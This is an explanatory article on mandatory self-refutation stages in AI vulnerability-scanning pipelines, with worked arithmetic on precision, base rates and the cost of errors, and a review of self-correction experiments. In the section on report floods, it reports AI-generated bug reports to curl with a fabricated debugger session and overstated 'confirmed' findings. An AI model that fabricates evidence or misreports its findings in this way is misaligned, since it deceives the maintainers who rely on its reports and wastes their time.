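# Mandatory self-refutation stages in AI agent pipelines and their effect on precision

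## What a self-refutation stage is and why pipelines have one

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can read files, execute commands or search the web and then act on the results. An agent pipeline divides a larger job among several such runs in a set order, each working on the output of the one before. These pipelines are common in software security, where the job is usually to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, a guide to an open-source framework from the company's security lab, describes a pipeline that first divides a code repository into components and records each component's purpose and how much untrusted input reaches it. Later stages need that information to decide what counts as a security problem. For example, if a command-line tool exists to run whatever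 script its user supplies, a user's ability to make it run commands may be a bug, but it gives an attacker no new capability.

The searching stage of an AI agent pipeline produces candidate findings, which are claims that an agent has proposed but the pipeline has not yet accepted. A candidate might be a bug in a program, a fact in a research summary, or an error in a document. Because some candidates are wrong, a self-refutation stage, or refutation stage, prompts a model or agent, called the refuter, to disprove each one. Only the candidates that survive go into the report. The stage is called "self-refutation" because the refuter is often the same model that made the findings, working under different instructions.

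### The four outcomes and how to count them

A candidate is either true or false, and the refuter either keeps or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts for each outcome in a pipeline that proposed 100 candidates.

| | True candidates | False candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Rejected | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

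Precision is the share of reported findings that are true. Without the refutation stage, the pipeline would have reported all 100 candidates, and its precision would have been 40%. This is the base rate, the share of candidates that are true before filtering. With the stage, 36 of the 48 reported findings are true, so precision is 75%.

Two further measures describe the refuter itself. The kept share, or sensitivity, is the share of true candidates that it lets through, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The caught share, or specificity, is the share of false candidates that it rejects, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The four true findings in the rejected row are false rejections, lost in the process of improving precision.

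Recall is the share of all true findings that get reported, where the total includes those no agent proposed. A stage that only removes candidates cannot raise recall. If the code in this example has 50 real flaws and the search found 40 of them, recall is 80% before the refutation stage and 72% after it.

The rejection rate is the share of all candidates, true or false, that the refuter rejects. In the example, it is 52%. It is the only measure a pipeline's operator can calculate without knowing which candidates were true, but it reveals little about how well the refuter separates true candidates from false ones. A refuter that rejected 52 candidates at random would have the same rejection rate, and precision would stay at about 40%. To learn the kept share, somebody has to check which of the rejected candidates were true.

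### How VulnHunter does it

The American bank Capital One released VulnHunter, an open-source security tool that runs on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on July 16, 2026. *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings*, by the software developer Schmalbach, describes the public prompt that governs the tool's refutation stage. The design is specific enough to serve as a model for this kind of stage.

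VulnHunter starts from the places where an attacker could send input, such as an API, a network message or a file upload, and traces the data through the application toward dangerous operations. This first pass produces candidate findings, and a verifier is then told to "DISPROVE" each one. The verifier first lists every candidate in a manifest, and it must produce a row with a verdict for each. It searches the whole codebase for defences the hunting agents may have missed, because an agent following one path through the code can easily overlook a check in a shared component. Before downgrading a finding, it must also recheck whether the code is reachable in production, the framework's built-in protections, and every place that calls the function. To declare a candidate false, it must cite evidence by file and line. Omitting a candidate without comment counts as a verification failure.

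Findings that survive refutation go on to a stage for producing a working exploit and a proposed fix. A separate agent with read-only access can check the fix later.

Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* calls this stage a "falsification engine" and says it looks for assumptions that do not hold, gaps in the logic of the attack, and conditions that would stop the attack from succeeding. The engine is meant to discard at once any finding that rests on unsupported assumptions. This conflicts somewhat with the prompt as Schmalbach describes it, which requires evidence for a rejection, so that a doubtful candidate stays in until the refuter finds the defence that defeats it. A pipeline that follows the prompt's rule will tend to have a higher kept share and a lower caught share than one that follows the announcement's. The difference matters a good deal to a team deciding whether to trust the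 tool when it reports nothing about a piece of code.

Other developers have openly chosen the second rule. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, documents a system called Neo in which each verifier treats every finding as a false positive until evidence it has gathered itself shows otherwise.

VulnHunter's prompt also includes the claim that about 50% of candidate findings have historically been false. Schmalbach found no sample, measurement method or benchmark behind the figure and advises readers to treat it as a calibration instruction, a hint about how readily the model should reject findings. Capital One gives no accuracy figures. It reports that it used the tool to find and fix vulnerabilities across thousands of its own repositories, which shows that the tool works at scale inside a large company. It is unknown how many real vulnerabilities the falsification engine discarded in those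 repositories.

### What "mandatory" adds, and what it risks

Many tools offer this kind of check on request. For example, *fp check*, a Claude Code plug-in from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, judges whether a suspected bug is a true or false positive and documents the evidence. It runs when a user asks whether a bug is real, and its instructions exclude quick scans where the user doesn't want verification. A pipeline with a mandatory refutation stage checks every candidate, including those so convincing that a busy developer or a confident model would have accepted them without checking.

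Making the stage mandatory also creates a record. When a model reviews a long list of its own findings in free prose, some findings go missing between stages, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the model rejected or overlooked them. A manifest with one verdict per finding makes this clear, and a few lines of code can check it against the original list. Outsiders can also audit the manifest. Schmalbach would begin any evaluation of a security tool with its table of rejected candidates, because it shows whether the refuter followed every call site or merely asserted that a defence existed somewhere.

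A devil's-advocate prompt orders a model to argue against a claim, whatever the model would otherwise conclude. Language models are good at producing arguments on demand, so a refuter given this instruction may invent a flaw in a correct finding. Schmalbach lists this among the ways VulnHunter's second pass can go wrong, along with missing a defence that exists and applying a correct rule to the wrong path through the code. Requiring file-and-line evidence partly addresses the problem, because it stops a refuter from dismissing a finding with a general remark about input validation and lets a human check the objection quickly. The refuter can still cite a real line that has no bearing on the attack.

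The documentation of a small security tool, Mantis' *Multi-Step Evidence*, attributes the problem to bias in a single verifier, which rejects real findings if set to be sceptical and accepts hallucinated ones if set to be permissive. The tool therefore runs three rounds. The first rejects every finding it can. The second reviews those rejections and restores the findings it judges real. The third tests the remaining findings again with new requests, in a session without the earlier conversation. The documentation reports no measurements of this design, so it is better evidence that developers have run into false rejections than that three rounds correct them.

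### Neighbouring techniques

Several other ways of checking a model's work resemble a refutation stage, and discussions of agent design often run them together.

When a model revises an answer, it reads what it wrote and produces a new version. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on reasoning problems. Revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, whereas a refuter's decision is to keep or reject, and the worst it can do to a true finding is to remove it. (VulnHunter's verifier may also lower a finding's severity, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

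Scoring gives each answer a number, with or without a reason, and someone then sets a threshold or picks the highest score. In a refutation stage, the reason matters most, because others can test a rejection that cites a particular check in a particular file.

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human or machine judge decides between them. A refutation stage has a model that attacks the finding but usually none that defends it, so if the refuter misreads the finding, no second model can object.

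Running a test is different in kind because it brings in external feedback, which is information the model did not produce by reasoning alone. If a program crashes on a given input, the crash does not depend on any model's opinion. *OpenAnt* (2026) presents an open-source system for finding vulnerabilities, with separate stages for adversarial verification and for dynamic testing, in which the system runs code. Many pipelines combine the two. Neo's verifiers, for example, presume a finding false, as a refuter would, and then try to reproduce it. Access to tools is not enough to eliminate false positives, though. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a conference talk on the hacking agents of the company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) flatly rejected the idea that false positives would disappear once agents could run commands and try to confirm their own findings.

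### The flood of reports

Developers built these stages because false findings had become easy to produce but still took a lot of work to check. According to Lennon's *Capital One Open Sources AI-Powered 'VulnHunter' Security Tool*, Chris Nims, Capital One's chief information security officer, named "overwhelming false positives" as the problem that prompted VulnHunter. Google gave much the same reason for its own scanning framework, also called Mantis, according to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026). In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security consultancy SRLabs explains that automated systems generate plausible accounts of vulnerabilities with little effort, and the software's maintainers have to validate them. SRLabs advises organisations to demand something falsifiable before anyone has to work on a finding, such as a minimal reproducer, a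 failing test or an argument that traces a path from untrusted input to a sensitive action. A refutation stage applies the same principle one step earlier and moves some of the validation work back to whoever runs the scanner.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data that has more than twenty billion installations. From April 2019, the project paid rewards for vulnerability reports through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recalled in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk submissions grew intense during 2025 and early 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the rewards would stop on January 31, 2026, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

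The slides from Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), show one of these reports. It blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened, and the debugger session offered as proof was made up, down to the contents of the processor's registers. The tone was polite and confident throughout. A refuter with access to the source code ought to catch a report like that in seconds by searching for the function's name. A maintainer can do the same, but the slides describe the burnout that comes from having to explain many times a day that a reported problem isn't real.

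The project moved its reports to GitHub when it closed the bounty, but found that this was a mistake. Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that it returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. The invented reports then almost stopped. In *ignore the slop* (2026), posted in October, he wrote that they had disappeared in the spring and that current reports were typically accurate but far too long. Removing the rewards and better models may both have helped, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects in curl's case.

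The maintainers got no relief, because within a few months the project received hundreds of reports, all made with some help from AI. They were so overloaded that from October 26 they required reporters to file all but the most serious claims in public, a change Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The remaining errors are subtler, as AI tools are now good at finding bugs but still poor at judging which ones are vulnerabilities. Stenberg concedes that human reporters also get this wrong.

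In May 2026 the curl project received a report made with Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. A note on method stated that the main session had re-verified every candidate against the source code before recording it. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that after some hours of work, curl's security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The note mentions no instruction to disprove the candidates, so this was ordinary self-checking and is little evidence of how a refuter would have done. A refuter that read only the source code could also have failed to reject those three, because the facts that ruled them out were in the documentation.

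The second scan came in November from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that sign up. It sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with code to reproduce them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as "just bugs" and found that three were not bugs at all. The last was wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as true positives, and 91% if any real defect does. Anthropic claims a true-positive rate of 94.2% for the flaws its models find. The security firm VulnCheck questions that figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) because it is unclear how duplicates and withdrawn findings are counted.

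A refuter that checked only whether each defect was real would have correctly kept 36 of those 45 reports, and the maintainers would still have received them. To filter them out, it would have had to challenge the claim that the defects endangered anyone, and for that it would have needed curl's threshold for treating a defect as a vulnerability. The project had raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities shortly before the scan arrived.

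## The arithmetic of filtering: when rejecting findings raises precision

A refutation stage raises precision only if it rejects false candidates at a higher rate than true ones. The size of the gain depends on the base rate *b*, the kept share *s* and the caught share *c*.

### Precision after the stage

Of all the candidates, a share *b* is true, and the refuter keeps a share *s* of those, so true survivors make up *b·s* of the original list. The remaining 1 − *b* are false, and the refuter lets through a share 1 − *c* of them. Precision after the stage is the number of true survivors divided by the number of all survivors:

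precision = *b·s* / (*b·s* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for systems that sample answers from a language model until a verifier accepts one.

Suppose a pipeline proposes 200 candidates, of which 50 are true, so the base rate is 25%. A lenient refuter with *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6 keeps 45 of the 50 true candidates and lets through 60 of the 150 false ones. The pipeline reports 105 findings, and 43% of them are true.

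The calculation is easier with odds, the number of true findings for each false one. Before the stage, the odds are 50 to 150, or one third. The stage multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *c*). For the lenient refuter, this factor is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so the odds rise to 0.75, or 45 to 60.

Precision therefore rises only if *s* is greater than 1 − *c*, meaning a true candidate is more likely to survive than a false one. If the two are equal, the verdicts are independent of whether a candidate is true, and precision stays at the base rate. If *s* is smaller, precision falls, which could happen if long, detailed reports of real flaws gave a refuter more to object to than vague reports of imaginary ones.

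Filtering always multiplies recall by *s*, however high the caught share is. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a measured example from software repair, in which an agent wrote one patch for each reported issue and a language model scored it. Discarding every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

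### What a rejection rate leaves open

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a pipeline for finding defects in software and technical standards. Its reviewing stages rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The same rate in the example would leave 42 of the 200 candidates. A refuter that chose at random would keep about 10 of the 50 true ones, and precision would stay at 25%. All 42 survivors would be true if the refuter rejected true candidates only after it had run out of false ones, and all would be false if it rejected every true candidate.

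A rejection rate of 79% is compatible with any precision from 0% to 100%. The better evidence for Agarwal's pipeline is that software maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of its findings. Agarwal did not measure recall.

A low rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds that judge models checking transaction-handling agents for faults detect only about a fifth of the fault patterns. As an order-of-magnitude illustration, the paper puts the true fault rate between 29% and 56% when such a judge flags one case in ten, depending on how often it raises false alarms. A judge that flags nothing gives no information about the fault rate, and neither does a weak refuter that passes every candidate.

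### How much depends on the base rate

The lenient refuter multiplies the odds by 2.25 at every base rate, but the resulting precision varies widely. The last column shows the caught share a refuter would need to reach 90% precision with the same 90% kept share.

| Base rate | Precision after the lenient refuter | Caught share needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 11% | 99.5% |
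| 25% | 43% | 96.7% |
| 50% | 69% | 90% |
| 75% | 87% | 70% |

Dolan-Gavitt illustrated the problem with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a test for them has to be extremely accurate. Axelsson's 1999 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* had reached the same conclusion about intrusion detection software, where the false alarm rate limits performance.

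A refuter has an easier job than a scanner that examines every line of code, because the search has already concentrated the true findings. Improving the search can also raise precision as much as improving the refuter. If a better hunting agent triples the odds that a finding is true before the refutation stage, the odds after it triple as well.

At a high base rate, the stage can do more harm than good. Of the 45 reports that OSS-Scanner sent to curl, 41 described real defects of some kind. If all 41 count as true, the lenient refuter would have rejected about four of them along with two or three of the four false reports, raising precision from 91% to 96%. This refuter rejects more true reports than false ones once the base rate passes about 86%.

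All this assumes that *s* and *c* stay the same when the candidates change, and they may not. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and measured what share of each model's wrong programs passed the original tests. Stronger models wrote fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of those passed, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A team that upgrades its hunting agent should therefore measure its refuter again.

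### A stricter refuter or a better one

A strict refuter with *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.85 would keep 30 true candidates and, on average, 22.5 false ones, for a precision of 57%. It would also lose 20 true findings, compared with five for the lenient refuter. A developer who published only the precision could present the strict refuter as an improvement, even though both results could come from the same model, prompted in one case to reject more readily.

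The usual tool for separating strictness from skill is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the refuter scores how sound each candidate looks and the pipeline rejects everything below a cut-off, every candidate survives at the lowest cut-off. Raising the cut-off removes false candidates, along with some true ones. The ROC curve plots the share of true candidates that survive, *s*, against the share of false candidates that survive, 1 − *c*, for every possible cut-off.

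A refuter that scored candidates at random would produce a straight diagonal line. Changing the cut-off moves a refuter along its own curve, while better discrimination lifts the whole curve, so more true candidates survive for the same number of false ones. For example, a refuter with *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.85 would catch the same share of false candidates as the strict refuter, lose no more true findings than the lenient one, and reach 67% precision.

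Dorner and colleagues prove that a stricter cut-off always raises precision when the ROC curve bends steadily in one direction, as it often does. A gain in precision after someone adds "be more sceptical" to a prompt is therefore no evidence that the refuter has become better at telling true from false. If some false candidates score as high as the best true ones, precision levels off below 100% however high the cut-off is. Dorner and colleagues also show that results at lenient settings can't predict this limit, because two verifiers with identical results there can perform very differently at strict settings, so a team that intends to run its refuter strictly has to test it at strict settings.

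In Iyengar's experiment with 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, a shift in scores looked like a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from a large Llama model more often than wrong answers from a small one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the cut-off separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's answers, both right and wrong, had received higher scores.

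Teams can compare two refuter prompts the same way, by matching their kept shares and then comparing their caught shares. This requires the refuter to give a score. If it gives only verdicts, teams can run several versions of each prompt, from lenient to strict, to get a few points on each curve.

### Several refuters with a veto each

Some pipelines run several refuters and reject a candidate if any of them objects. In the first stage of Agarwal's pipeline, a candidate survives only if two adversarial agents both fail to produce a refutation grounded in the code and a third agent makes a plausible case that the flaw is exploitable. Medicine has an equivalent rule for combining tests, called "believe the negative". Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* that this rule cannot raise sensitivity above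 that of a single test.

If the refuters make their errors independently, their shares multiply. After *k* passes, a share *s*^*k* of the true candidates and (1 − *c*)^*k* of the false ones remain. Repeating the lenient refuter on the 200 candidates gives these results:

| Independent passes | True findings kept | False findings kept | Precision | Kept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 60 | 43% | 90% |
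| 2 | 40.5 | 24 | 63% | 81% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 9.6 | 79% | 73% |
| 5 | 29.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 59% |

Three independent passes keep more true findings than one pass by the strict refuter, and fewer than half as many false ones. They distinguish true findings from false ones better because each pass adds new information.

A second pass by the same model will often repeat the errors of the first. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives formulas that account for this kind of dependence by adding a covariance term to each product. If two passes have the same accuracy and their verdicts have a correlation of *r*, the share of true candidates that survive both is *s*² + *r·s*(1 − *s*), and the share of false candidates is (1 − *c*)² + *r·c*(1 − *c*). When *r* is 1, these reduce to *s* and 1 − *c*, so the second pass changes nothing.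 When *r* is 0.5, a second lenient pass leaves about 43 true and 42 false findings, and precision is 50% instead of the 63% expected from independent passes.

Fanshawe and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume independence, using data on a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. One positive result was enough to count as a detection, which is the opposite of a veto. If the two tests were independent, together they would be expected to detect 99% of cancers. They detected 90%, no more than the first test alone, though only ten patients had cancer.

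An extra pass can lower precision. Suppose two lenient passes err independently on true candidates but always agree on false ones. Then 40.5 true and 60 false findings survive, and precision falls from 43% to 40%. This would happen if the false findings rested on a misconception that the model holds every time, while the model invented its objections to true findings at random. As with a single stage, each further pass raises precision only if the true candidates that have survived so far are more likely to survive it than the false ones.

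Iyengar derives a similar condition for majority votes and tests it with eight judge models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by only 2.6%. It lowered the highest attainable precision on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change raised the highest attainable precision on 86% of the problems. The value of extra calls depends on the task, so a team needs to test them on its own findings before paying for them.

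Each veto also adds another chance of losing a true finding, and agreement among refuters offers little protection when they share a mistake. In one of Agarwal's cases, the refuters unanimously rejected an overflow in the image colour library lcms2 because the smallest file that would trigger it seemed to be 174 megabytes. An agent with the different task of searching for other combinations of dimensions then found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

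The order of the checks affects how much work they take. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for tropical diseases, describes the usual practice in HIV testing, where everyone first takes a highly sensitive test and those who test positive then take a highly specific one. The second test can be expensive because few people need it. A pipeline can put a quick, lenient refuter first and save slower checks, such as building an exploit, for the findings that pass.

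### What to do with a doubtful finding

Whether a stage is worth its losses depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *C* be the cost of checking a false report and *V* the loss from dropping a true finding. If a candidate has a probability *p* of being true, reporting it costs (1 − *p*)·*C* on average and dropping it costs *p·V*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *V*)

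The rule is well established in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. This threshold is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *V* and *H* with *C* gives the rule for findings.

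Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. If a false report wastes two hours and a missed vulnerability is as bad as losing 98 hours, the threshold for reporting is 2%, so a team should report a finding that has only a 5% chance of being real. Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different baselines. Checking a true report takes time too, so *V* should be the value of learning about the flaw minus the time spent checking the report.

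Without a refuter, people check 150 false reports among the 200 candidates. The lenient refuter cuts this to 60 but loses five true findings, and the strict one cuts it to 22.5 but loses 20. By the rule above, ignoring the cost of running the refuter, the strict one is best if *V* is less than 2.5 times *C*, and the lenient one is best if *V* is between 2.5 and 18 times *C*. If *V* is higher than that, reporting all the candidates is best.

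The same reasoning applies to the default verdict, which a refuter gives when it can neither refute nor confirm a candidate. If such candidates are true as often as candidates in general (25% of the time in the example), "reject if unsure" is the better default when *V* is less than three times *C*, and "keep if unsure" is better when *V* is more than that. Neo's presumption that a finding is false suits reports of minor flaws sent to overworked volunteers. The rule in VulnHunter's prompt, which requires evidence for a rejection, makes more sense for a bank that scans its own code, since the bank both pays for the checking and would suffer the attack. Someone who sends reports to strangers bears neither consequence directly, and so has little reason to set the threshold where the recipients would want it.

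Sending a candidate to a person is a third option. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how Pauker and a colleague extended the medical model to two thresholds in 1980. The doctor dismisses the disease below the lower threshold, treats it above the upper one, and investigates further in between. If a reviewer can settle a candidate correctly with effort *R*, review has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *R*/*V* and 1 − *R*/*C*. For example, if a review takes half an hour, a false report takes up two hours of its recipient's time and a missed flaw loses ten hours, the pipeline should send a person every candidate with a probability between 5% and 75%.

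That range is wide because the reviewer is four times as fast as the recipient. If the reviewer is the maintainer who would have received the report anyway, *R* equals *C*, the range disappears, and sending a candidate for review is the same as reporting it.

These rules need a probability, and a refuter's stated confidence may not be a reliable one. Elkan describes a similar problem with a simple type of statistical classifier, which ranks cases in roughly the right order but tends to give probabilities that are too extreme. The remedy is to find the cut-off by experiment. For a refuter, this means checking how often the candidates it marked "unsure" were true.

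### Estimating how many true findings the refuter rejects

Recipients check a pipeline's reports, so its precision usually becomes known eventually, but normally nobody checks the findings it rejects. Screening programmes have the same gap when only people with a positive result go on to the definitive test. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates of accuracy are biased unless they adjust for this gap.

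One remedy is to plant candidates the team knows to be true and count how many survive. If 36 of 40 survive, the estimated kept share is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. The planted candidates have to resemble the hunting agents' own output, including its gaps and clumsy wording, or the test will be unrealistic. Famous vulnerabilities are a poor choice because the model may remember them from its training data. Planting false candidates in the same way measures the caught share.

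Once a team knows both shares, it can work back from the share of candidates that survive to the base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction for judge models, which in the terms used here is

*b* = (share surviving + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

In the example, the lenient refuter passes 105 of 200 candidates, or 52.5%, so the formula gives 0.125/0.5, or 25%, the correct base rate. The denominator, Youden's J, is a standard summary of a test's quality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. An error of five percentage points in the share surviving shifts the estimated base rate by ten points when J is 0.5 and by fifty points when J is 0.1.

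The other remedy is to audit a random sample of the rejects. This tests the refuter on the candidates it actually faced, but it takes more work because someone has to determine whether each rejected finding was correct. The auditor should not rely on the refuter's reasoning and should run the code where possible.

An audit of rejected findings may turn up no true ones even if some exist. If a share *q* of the rejects is true, the chance of drawing *n* rejects without finding a true one is about (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *q* of about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

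Suppose a pipeline ten times the size of the example rejects 950 of 2,000 candidates, and 450 of the survivors are true. An auditor checks 100 random rejects and finds them all false. The upper limit on the share of rejects that are true is then 3%, so the rejects contain at most about 29 true findings, and the kept share is at least 450/479, or 94%. A refuter with a kept share of 90% would have left 50 true findings among the rejects, and the auditor would have expected to see about five of them.

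The upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using such limits to be safe can backfire when later decisions rely on them. A team that treated 3% as the actual share would probably overstate its losses and might abandon a useful refuter.

The audit also helps apply the cost rule, under which rejecting a group of candidates is worthwhile only if the share of true findings among them is below *C*/(*C* + *V*). If *V* is ten times *C*, the threshold is 9%, and a clean audit of 100 rejects is enough to justify the stage. If *V* is fifty times *C*, the threshold is about 2%, and the team would need a clean audit of just over 150. Even if the overall share is low, it can be much higher in some groups, such as candidates that the refuter dismissed without citing any code, so those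 are worth sampling separately.

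## Experiments on models correcting themselves without outside help

A refuter's kept share and caught share depend on how well a model can judge work like its own. Much of the evidence on this comes from experiments on intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information. Few of these experiments involve a filter, but several count how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one and how often it corrects a wrong one, which gives rough estimates of both shares.

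### The first results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used a three-step prompt in which the model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again with that feedback in view. It could repeat the last two steps once. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three datasets: GSM8K, grade-school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, questions that require several facts and that the models had to answer from memory.

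Earlier studies had reported large gains from prompts like this one. Huang and colleagues pointed out that those studies had used the correct answers as a stopping signal, so the model revised an answer only if it was wrong. They ran the test with and without the signal. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model and dataset | First answer | With stopping signal | One round, no signal | Two rounds, no signal |
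|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

With the signal, a model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one, and it gets another try whenever it is wrong. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so random guessing among the untried options would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. Most of the apparent self-correction on that dataset could therefore have come from the signal.

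Without the signal, accuracy fell in all four cases. It also fell by only a point or two for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K for Meta's Llama 2. The team tried three wordings of the review prompt on these two models, and all three lowered accuracy, though by very different amounts.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. It changed more answers on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often related to the question and a request to look for problems can push the model toward one of them. More generally, the researchers suggest that if the first answer is already the best the model can give, a request to review it adds no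 information and can only push the model away from that answer.

### Equal prompts and equal budgets

Some of the earlier gains came from a poor first prompt. In Self-Refine, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output. In one test of the method, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear, but in the feedback step the model was asked to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test, self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, coverage rose to 81.8% with a single call, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

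Developers can misread a pipeline's results in the same way. If only the refuter's prompt explains what counts as a vulnerability, the refutation stage will raise precision, but giving the hunting agent the same explanation might raise it as much at lower cost.

Self-correction also takes more model calls than a single answer, so it needs to be compared with other ways of using those calls. The simplest is majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revised their own. A single answer was right on 76.7% of GSM8K problems. With six responses each, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, which gave the debate a second round, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

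Most later comparisons agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of debate's apparent gains to majority voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small open models on four sets of questions. Single answers averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and a vote over nine answers 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, because each copy had to read the others' answers. The same study also had models write biographies of computer scientists. The share of checkable claims that were correct was 54.6% for a single model, 55.6% for debate and 64.6% for the control of nine independent samples.

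Debate among copies of a small model may be no more accurate than one model revising its own answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens for equal or lower accuracy. In some settings, the copies adopted the majority's answer without examining it in up to 85.5% of cases. A few results slightly favour debate over voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a small average advantage, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where GPT-4o had to infer unstated attributes of products, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7% with ten calls each.

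In a bug-hunting pipeline, voting would mean running the hunting agent several times and reporting only the findings that recur. This could be a strong alternative to a refuter, but it would discard a real flaw that only one run in nine finds, which a good refuter would keep. These tests do not reveal that weakness because every run answers the same exam question, whereas different runs of a hunting agent can find different flaws.

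### The conditions for a fair test

A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned these criticisms into a checklist. It distinguishes three questions that earlier papers had often confused:

- Can a model improve its own best first answer unaided?
- Can it do so with outside information?
- Is the final answer better than other methods would produce?

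To answer the first question, an experiment must not use the correct answers during revision and must give the model the best possible prompt for its first attempt. To answer the third, it must compare self-correction with a strong method that uses a similar amount of computation. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for example by how often it detects an error.

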